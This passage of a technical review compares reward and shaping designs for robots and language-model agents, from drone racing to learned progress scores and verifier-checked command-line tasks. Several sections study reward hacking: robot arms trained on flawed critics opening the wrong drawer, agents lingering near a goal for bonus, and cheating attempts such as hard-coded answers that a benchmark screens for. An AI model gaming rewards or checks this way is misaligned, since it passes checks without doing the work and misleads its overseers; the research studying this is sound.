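The end-of-episode reward let the robot handle harder terrain, but training was less reliable, and a change of random seed could make it fail altogether. The table doesn't show this because it doesn't count failed runs. On hardware, the robot jumped a 60 cm gap and climbed a 55 cm box, well short of the simulated limits. Rudin and colleagues chose easier terrain for practical reasons, and on harder terrain the robot's estimates of its own position and surroundings weren't good enough. The climb needed an external motion-capture system.

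### Distance and velocity on a race track

*Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* compares the two basic measures of progress on simulated one-tenth-scale cars. One reward is the distance gained along a reference line. The other is the car's velocity along that line, minus a penalty for straying to the side. Each reward was tested with two reference lines, the centre line of the track and a line of minimum curvature, which cuts the corners as a racing driver would. The cars also received a reward of 1 for finishing a lap and a penalty of 1 for crashing. With obstacles on the track, each car drove 1,000 test laps.

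| Reward | Lap time, empty track | Lap time, obstacles | Laps completed, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing and crashing only | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Distance, centre line | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Distance, minimum-curvature line | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Velocity, centre line | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Velocity, minimum-curvature line | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |

Both progress rewards made the cars faster than rewards based only on finishing and crashing did, but neither was consistently better than the other in the table. On the empty track, cars rewarded for reducing distance were a second faster with the centre line, while cars rewarded for velocity were a second faster with the other line. With obstacles, cars rewarded for velocity were faster with both lines, but the fastest velocity version also crashed most often.

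The paper attributes velocity's advantage to its indicating where the car will be next. That can't be the whole explanation, because velocity along a line, summed over a lap, is nearly the same quantity as distance along it. The two rewards differ much more in weight. The distance reward adds up to 0.5 per lap. The velocity reward is 0.04 per step at top speed, so a car that averages half its top speed earns 0.02 per step, or 17 over an 8.5-second lap with 0.01-second steps. Even if the car chose an action only at every tenth step, it would earn 1.7, which is more than three times the distance reward and more than the penalty for a crash. The study therefore changes the size of the reward as well as its type. The weights were set by hand, with the aim of high completion rates.

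The learned part of the controller also had little room to change how the car raced. A conventional program steered the car along the minimum-curvature line, and the network only corrected that steering. On the empty track, the program alone took 7.2 s, faster than any of the trained cars.

### Drones without a progress reward

Racing drones are usually trained with a reward based on the signed distance to the next gate. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, replaced it with rewards for winning. A drone gets 10 for passing a gate while ahead of its opponent, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It also receives small penalties for spinning fast and for crashing. The researchers call this reward sparse, but a drone on their figure-of-eight course passes a gate six times in a lap of about five seconds,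 so it seldom goes a full second without a reward.

They first trained single drones with each kind of reward and tested each policy in 50 trials of three laps. Some courses had no obstacles, and others had obstacles that forced the drone to move away from a gate before reaching it.

| Course | Signed distance: success, lap time | Gate and lap rewards: success, lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100%, 4.76 s | 100%, 5.29 s |
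| Figure of eight, obstacles | 0% | 98%, 5.72 s |
| Six gates | 98%, 5.68 s | 94%, 6.42 s |
| Six gates, obstacles | 0% | 0%, 10.08 s |

The signed distance reward gave faster laps on open courses but never produced a complete run on courses with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the gate. Judging by the collision counts, the penalty seems to have caused two kinds of failure. On the figure-of-eight course, the drones hit gates or obstacles 175 times in 50 trials. On the six-gate course, they hit nothing but still didn't finish a lap, apparently because they stalled.

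*E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a progress reward can work among obstacles. Its drone, trained with a heavily weighted gate-distance reward, completed every test on three courses with random obstacles. The drone saw the obstacles through a depth camera, had an extra reward term for avoiding them, and trained in stages, starting on an empty course. Pasumarti and colleagues' drones received no information about the obstacles and had to learn where the obstacles were from the drones' own position. The two sets of courses differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the total failure of the signed distance reward can't come from its formula alone.

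Pasumarti and colleagues then trained two drones against each other. In simulation, a drone trained this way with gate and lap rewards beat one trained alone with the distance reward in all 50 races on the figure of eight and in 42 of 50 on the six-gate course, both without obstacles. Drones trained with the same gate and lap rewards but no opponent seldom beat those trained with the distance reward, except among obstacles. Adding an opponent and an overtaking reward to the distance reward didn't help, and often led to more defeats.

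The competitive drone had also learned to adjust its speed to the state of the race. It averaged 5.9 m/s against a working opponent and slowed to 5.3 m/s after the opponent crashed. The opponent could no longer take its gate rewards, so flying faster only added risk. A drone trained with the distance reward has no such reason to slow down.

On physical drones flying the figure of eight, average speed differed from simulation by 0.43 m/s for the competitive policy and 0.76 m/s for the distance-reward policy. The competitive policy also crashed less often and was the only one to complete the course with obstacles. But the two policies differed both in their reward and in whether they trained against an opponent, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the opponent explains the better results, because training against an unpredictable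 rival may prepare a drone for unexpected conditions in real flight.

The evidence from real races is limited because each pairing raced only three times. The competitive drone beat the distance-reward drone directly, but their win rates across all opponents on the figure of eight were equal. The competitive drone drew all three races against a weak rival whose erratic flying made it crash. On the six-gate course, the competitive drone won two races against the distance-reward drone and drew the third.

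Sun and colleagues instead removed the progress term from rewards that had one, in four drone tasks. They trained with both PPO and a method that calculates exactly how each action affects the reward by working backward through the simulator's equations. In hovering, landing and following a path, leaving out any of the main terms made the drone perform worse. In racing, the progress term dominated the result. Its weight was 0.9 in their example settings, while each of the other terms had a weight of 0.002 or less.

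This shows less about progress rewards than it seems to, because the "progress" term for hovering and path following is a penalty on the distance itself. Without it, the remaining terms in the hovering example only favour a slow, steady drone with the right orientation, wherever it is. Removing the term therefore removes the target, so any drone would do worse. Testing whether a reduction in distance works better than some other signal would require replacing the term with that signal.

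The method that backpropagates through the simulator needs some kind of progress reward. A reward for arriving doesn't change when the drone moves slightly, except at the boundary of the goal, so it provides no gradient to follow. With suitable rewards, the method trained the four tasks in about 1,200 seconds on average, compared with 4,150 for PPO.

The racing formula is worth checking before copying, because the bars in it are probably a notation error. Sun and colleagues print the progress reward as λ ‖d(t−1) − d(t)‖, where the bars make a negative difference positive. Taken literally, the formula would reward flying away from the gate as much as flying toward it, but they describe a reward for reducing the distance.

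### How much the weights matter

All these comparisons depend on how the researchers chose the weights, and a reward may do badly because its weight was poorly chosen. Wang and colleagues gave every alternative the weights of their own reward, and Rudin and colleagues left the closeness reward untuned. The researchers in the car study and Pasumarti and colleagues tuned each reward, which is fairer, but their results still depend on how well they tuned.

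In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues varied the reward weights. They trained a simulated humanoid whose main task was to run at commanded speeds, and added three shaping terms to the reward, for an upright torso, a body height of 60 cm and a regular leg position. In the direct form, the robot receives the value of each term at every step. In the potential form, it receives only the change in that value, as in potential-based shaping. They trained ten policies with each form and ten without shaping, and compared them only on the original reward.

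Potential-based shaping hardly sped up learning. Robots trained with potential-based shaping, direct shaping or no shaping reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, though the potential-based group learned slightly faster and performed slightly better. Its final reward also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for direct shaping and 2.0 without shaping. Robots trained without shaping ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both forms of shaping corrected this.

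The larger difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weight of each shaping term by factors between 0.1 and 10. This barely changed the results with the potential form, but with the direct form, a high weight made the robot run worse to maintain its posture, especially when the term rewarded an upright torso, because a runner has to lean into turns.

A badly chosen weight matters little in the potential form because the total reward is so small. At 100 steps a second, ten seconds of running earns at most 10,000 for matching the commanded velocity. The direct reward for staying upright, with a weight of 5, adds at most 5,000 over the same time, or 50,000 if the weight is ten times as large. In the potential form, the changes cancel, so the total can't exceed 1 with a weight of 1, or 10 after the same increase.

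Even at the original weights, the direct form had a stronger effect on the robots' running height. Robots trained with it ran at an average height of 59.6 cm, almost exactly the 60 cm that Jeon and colleagues had picked by hand. Robots trained with the potential form ran at 63.9 cm and collected more of the original reward.

Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping terms because training was unstable with it. Without it, the exact guarantee of Ng and colleagues no longer holds, and the shaping has the same form as the signed distance reward, with posture in place of distance. A signed distance reward should therefore still work better with a badly chosen weight than a closeness reward that the robot collects at every step. But the humanoid starts near the posture it should keep and seldom has to leave it for long. A robot behind a wall has to move away from its goal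 for longer, and a larger weight on the signed distance reward also increases the penalty for that detour.

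## When progress is estimated by a model or by tests

Some tasks, such as folding a shirt or repairing a program, have no distance to measure, so designers use a progress score that is 0 at the start of the task and 1 when it is complete. For robots, the score usually comes from a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction. For agents that work on software, it can come from a program that checks which parts of the work are correct. The score can then replace minus the distance as the potential, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in the score.

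A network's progress score can be too high in situations that nobody anticipated, and training steers the agent toward whatever scores well. The designer of a distance reward knows what it measures, although distance can also mislead when a wall blocks the direct path to the goal.

### Learning a score from recordings

The easiest labels to produce for such a network are based on time. If a recording of a successful attempt runs from time t₀ to completion at time t₁, the image at time t gets the label (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀), so the image halfway through gets 0.5. These labels always rise over time. But a robot in training drops things and loses progress, and a network that has seen only rising labels may still predict that progress is increasing when this happens. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) try to correct this in *Event2Reward*.

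They give the example of a cup that slips from the gripper on its way to a shelf. It is hard to say how much progress the robot has kept, but it is clearly less than just before the drop. They therefore collected about 100,000 recordings of real robots, kept about 73,000, most of them failures, and marked where the robot stalled, lost progress or regained it. A language model annotated the recordings, people annotated them separately without seeing the model's annotations, and reviewers settled the conflicts.

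The network receives the instruction, the first image of the attempt, the five latest images and, if available, a picture of the finished task. On ordinary successes it learns from clock labels. When a robot loses something and recovers it, training penalises the score p of each image in between by

max(p − min(p_a, p_r) + m, 0)²

where p_a is the network's score just before the loss, p_r is its score after the recovery, and m is a margin, usually 0.1. Suppose p_a is 0.6 and p_r is 0.65. An image of the cup lying on the table then carries no penalty if it scores 0.5 or less, and a penalty of 0.01 if it still scores 0.6. The annotators never have to decide how much progress the robot lost.

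During the robot's own training the network stays fixed, and the reward is

r = task reward + γ p(t+1) − p(t)

with the potential set to zero when the episode ends. This is potential-based shaping with a learned potential. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the robot drops the cup, the drop loses about 0.3, and picking the cup up again earns it back. If the score follows the clock and rises to 0.61, the drop earns about 0.01, like any other step on the way to the shelf, and the robot gets no early sign that it did something wrong.

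Nie and colleagues compared ways of training the network on four simulated tasks, with five runs per task for each version. The table gives the robot's average success over 1.2 million steps of training. Its last column shows, for a separate set of recordings, how often the score was lower after an unrecovered loss than before it.

| What the network learned from | Robot's average success | Score lower after a loss |
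|---|---|---|
| No network, task reward only | 14.9% | |
| Clock labels | 19.6% | 42% |
| Clock labels and comparisons of whole attempts | 19.4% | 49% |
| Marked events | 8.3% | 59% |
| Clock labels and marked events | 36.7% | 54% |

The network trained on comparisons of whole attempts picked the successful attempt from a pair 95% of the time, but it was no more useful as a reward, because shaping depends on changes between neighbouring moments. With marked events alone, the scores were most often in the right order, but they varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, so the shaping reward was almost zero. Even the best version did not lower its score in nearly half of the comparisons after a loss.

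The full method uses a newer base network and much more training data. Nie and colleagues compared it with two published progress networks on 40 simulated tasks in four groups, using the same shaping formula for all three.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| With Robo-Dopamine's score | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
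| With Robometer's score | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| With Event2Reward's score | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

A learned score can be worse than none. Robometer's score lowered success on the "Goal" tasks by 10 points compared with using no learned score. Shaping of this form doesn't change which policy is best, but a misleading potential can still slow learning, and these runs had a fixed number of steps.

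After 30 minutes of training on real robot arms, the success rate on three insertion tasks was 60.0% with Event2Reward, 37.8% with Robometer and about 23% with the task reward alone. On three easier handling tasks, the rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and about 67%. Each task had three training runs per reward, with 20 test attempts after each run. In another comparison, the robot learned to insert a plug in 15 minutes instead of about 45, but each method was run only once.

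### A bonus that grows near completion

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, avoid training a network for progress altogether. They use CLIP, an existing network that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, which are similar when the picture fits the sentence. The designer describes the finished task, for example "The cabinet drawer is fully open", and the score is

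Φ = 0.7 × (similarity of the image to the sentence) − 0.3 × (similarity of the image to the first image)

The second term rewards any visible change from the start, whether or not the change helps. Zhang and colleagues checked the score on 18 pairs of successive images from six successful attempts, and it rose in 13. The score rose throughout in only two of the six attempts. Small objects caused the most trouble. In one task, the peg was about seven pixels wide in the image that CLIP received.

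The reward is

r = base + β A (1 + Δ), where A = 1/(1 + exp(−k(Φ − τ)))

The base is either Φ or its change, and Δ is the rise in Φ since the last step, or 0 if Φ fell. A is close to 0 far from the goal and close to 1 near it. Zhang and colleagues added A because changes in the potential shrink near the goal, which might make the last movements sluggish. The suggested settings are τ = 0.7, k = 10 and β = 0.5.

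But the bonus does reward lingering, because A depends on the level of the score and the agent earns it again at every step. At Φ = 0.9, A is 0.88, and an agent that stands still earns 0.44 per step, even if the base is only the change in Φ. With γ = 0.99, standing still indefinitely gives a discounted return of 44. If completing the task ends the episode, the reward for completion has to exceed that amount, or the best policy is to stop just short. Letting the episode continue after completion, as with other closeness rewards, helps only if the highest-scoring state is the finished task.

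The factor 1 + Δ is one-sided, but it gives an agent little reason to alternate between higher and lower scores. An agent that alternates between 0.8 and 0.9 earns about 0.43 per step on average, slightly less than one that stays at 0.9.

How much this matters in practice depends on the scale. CLIP's raw similarity between a picture and a matching sentence is usually about 0.3, so unless a program rescales it, Φ stays far below 0.7 and the bonus is close to zero. In the experiments that varied the weight, Zhang and colleagues also used β = 0.1 as the default and computed the reward only every 25 steps. If the agent earned nothing in between, staying at Φ = 0.9 was worth about 0.4.

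Zhang and colleagues added the new reward to the simulator's hand-made one and report faster and steadier learning than with the hand-made reward alone. The experiments therefore don't show how well an agent would learn from the language score by itself.

### A photograph of the goal

Rewarding signed differences in progress prevents an agent from gaining reward by looping, but it doesn't correct a wrong progress score. Suppose a network estimates the point robot's progress from camera images, and a life-size photograph of the goal hangs on a wall 1 m behind the starting point. The network's score p is 0 at the start, 1 at the real goal and 0.9 at the photograph, and it rises evenly on the way to either one. If the reward is p(t+1) − p(t), the robot can get a total reward of 0.9 by driving to the photograph and staying there.

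Without discounting, the real goal is still worth slightly more than the photograph. With γ = 0.99, the best policy is to park in front of the photograph, which is worth 0.71 because it is only 50 steps away. The real goal is 250 steps away and is worth 0.37.

If a sensor at the real goal gives a reward R on arrival, driving there from the start becomes the best choice when R is above about 4.2. A robot already at the photograph first loses 0.9 in progress reward by leaving, so for it, driving to the real goal is the best choice only when R is above about 10. With R = 5, the best policy therefore depends on where the robot is, and a robot that finds the photograph early in training may never leave.

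With the exact form, γ p(t+1) − p(t), and a potential of zero at the end, any positive R is enough, as it is for the detour round the U-shaped wall. Staying at the photograph then gives a reward of −0.009 per step, which over time cancels everything the robot earned by going there. The robot still gets its earliest rewards from the photograph, though, so it may be slow to find the real goal.

A network's scores also fluctuate from image to image. The fluctuations cancel under a signed reward, as position errors do in a distance reward, but they add up under a one-sided reward, which counts only increases. If a motionless robot's score alternates between 0.50 and 0.52, the robot earns 0.02 on every other step, or 10 over 1,000 steps, which is ten times the total reward for completing the task.

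### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how trained robots exploit such errors. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm opened the upper drawer further and didn't complete the task. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

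Luo and colleagues continued its training with different rewards and tested the results from 512 starting situations, classifying each attempt from the simulator's record of the drawers. Robometer estimates the probability of success from eight images, and RoboReward-8B, another published network, grades the attempt from 1 to 5. They also tried Robometer's published recipe, which adds a progress estimate and a small penalty at every step and ends the episode when the success estimate passes 0.6. For comparison, they trained some policies on the simulator's measure of completion. They did three or five runs with each reward. The table gives changes in percentage points.

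| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recipe with progress | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on redrawn images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A researcher who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement with every reward. Robometer would also have passed an accuracy check, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that got nowhere and were easy to recognise. Against wrong-object failures, the figure was only 54%, barely better than chance.

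Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for training that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Such training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by exp(score/T), where T sets how far the policy may move, and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. Suppose that T is 1 and that successes score 0.8, wrong-object failures 0.75 and other failures 0.1. Success then rises from 17% to 27% of attempts, and wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 21%. Wrong-object failures increase even though successes score higher, because both outcomes score well above the other failures, which become less common. If success scores 1 and everything else 0, success rises to 36% and wrong-object failures fall to 11%.

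Luo and colleagues also tested this explanation on a second task, in which the arm had to stack a particular cube and leave a decoy alone, with the cubes in one of three arrangements. Before training, they predicted the one arrangement in which Robometer's errors would grow. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

The errors carried over to a real arm, where each policy type was tested in 120 attempts. Wrong-object failures were 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with true completion.

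In the main experiment, the agent received the network's estimate as a reward once, at the end of each attempt. Rewarding signed changes in the estimate would have given the same undiscounted total, minus the starting score, so the agent would still have had an incentive to open the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues removed that incentive by redrawing each attempt with the objects that the instruction doesn't name back in their original positions, then scoring the new images with Robometer. This needs no labels, but it does need a simulator or some other way to redraw the scene.

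A verified completion reward can correct a wrong idea of what counts as finished, but it gives no training signal about side effects that the completion check leaves out. The reward for true completion raised the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer, whether or not they also completed the task, by 5.0 points, with an interval from about 0.6 to 9.6. An attempt that opens both drawers still counts as a success under that reward.

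Other experiments support this. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on the judgement of a general vision-language model (which reads both images and text) earned more and more predicted reward but never completed its task. The model kept marking the task as complete too early. In *ARS*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that several reward networks give a robot credit for progress when it handles the wrong object, even in simple pick-and-place scenes. Their alternative uses a vision-language model to write and check a timeline of events before scoring any image.

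### Progress checked against a known answer

For software, a program can check the work directly. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, built 1,170 tasks for language-model agents that work in a command line, such as turning six months of messy retail records into a clean database. For each task, a program generates the complete correct answer, writes it out as files, and then damages the files in known ways, such as duplicating or deleting records. The agent is given only the damaged files, while the scoring program has the correct result for every stage of the repair.

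Each task has a list of checkpoints. In the retail task, these include a readable database, correct fact tables, correct relations between tables and correct totals. Checkpoint v has a weight w(v), and the weights add up to 1. The potential is

Φ = sum over all checkpoints of w(v) × c(v)

where c(v) is the lowest partial score among checkpoint v and all the checkpoints it depends on. Correct totals that rest on a wrong fact table therefore earn nothing. The agent earns 0.25 times the change in Φ after every turn, and 1 more if it submits its work and a strict verifier accepts it. The total is

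R = (1 if the work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ at the end

Hu and colleagues deliberately keep the last Φ in the total, which gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping. They do this because of GRPO, a common method for training language models that rewards each attempt at a task for beating the average of a group of attempts. If every attempt in a group fails and all have the same total, the model learns nothing from that group. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time fails every attempt in 66% of groups of eight. Setting the last Φ to zero would bring back the problem of equal totals. In a test with 192 attempts at the retail task, none passed, but the attempts in each of the 24 groups ended with different values of Φ.

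They instead set Φ to 1 only for work that the verifier would accept, so an attempt that passes earns 1.25 and one that fails earns at most 0.25. An agent therefore can't gain on any single attempt by giving up a pass for partial progress. When an agent's results vary, though, training can still favour a policy that passes less often. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and otherwise reaches Φ = 0.9, and another passes 25% of the time and otherwise reaches 0.05. Their average rewards are 0.328 and 0.322, so training slightly favours the first. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only when the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

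Before accepting a task, they also run 14 attempts at cheating, including empty files, copies of the input and hard-coded answers, and require each to score 0 on both the verifier and Φ. The two scoring programs share no code, so a mistake in one won't necessarily appear in the other. This protects against known tricks, but an agent may find others during training.

The common alternative is to reward the fraction of tests that pass. Hu and colleagues object that this fraction measures only what the final tests check and ignores lost progress. The first objection is stronger. A report with the right column names might pass several format tests while every number in it is wrong. The second applies to a fraction computed once, at the end. If the tests were rerun after every turn, the fraction would fall whenever the agent broke something. Tev's total also depends only on the final files. None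 of the paper's ablations trains an agent on a test fraction, so the experiments don't test either objection.

The ablations compare Φ with other rewards, using a small model on 18 tasks outside the training set, with five attempts at each task.

| Reward in training | Average score | Best score in five attempts | Tasks solved in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 6% |
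| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Φ itself at every turn, plus pass | 0.29 | 0.35 | 6% |
| Change in Φ, plus pass | 0.29 | 0.40 | 11% |

The difference between 6% and 11% is a single task, so the scores are better evidence than the number of solved tasks. Agents rewarded with the level of Φ at every turn made longer attempts and more often ran out of room before submitting. This resembles lingering, but that version also differed from the full method by crediting each turn with only its own reward.

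A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, improved more clearly. On the same 18 tasks, its share of successful attempts rose from 12% to 16%, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 17% to 28%, matching GPT-6 Astra. On 18 harder tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, successful attempts rose from 4% to 10%, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5. Graders separate from Φ scored all these attempts, so tricks that only raise Φ can't explain the gains.

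### A small reward that took over

A bounded progress reward can still dominate training if the algorithm rescales it. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded language-model agents for predicting their next observation. The reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy, so it could add at most 0.1 to an episode in which success was worth 10. All eleven runs that combined this reward with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In a text game about household tasks, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks, because they had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened.

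GRPO usually subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail and have shaping totals of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. After normalisation they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Making the shaping reward ten times smaller leaves these normalised numbers unchanged. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. Without the division, the agents did as well as those with no prediction reward.

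Accurate prediction is not the same as progress on the task. Hu and colleagues argue that because Φ measures exact progress toward the correct answer, their reward is safe in groups where every attempt fails. As they describe it, their training also subtracts the group's average without dividing by the group's spread. This removes the amplification Wang found, so Tev's results don't show whether an accurate score alone would be enough protection.
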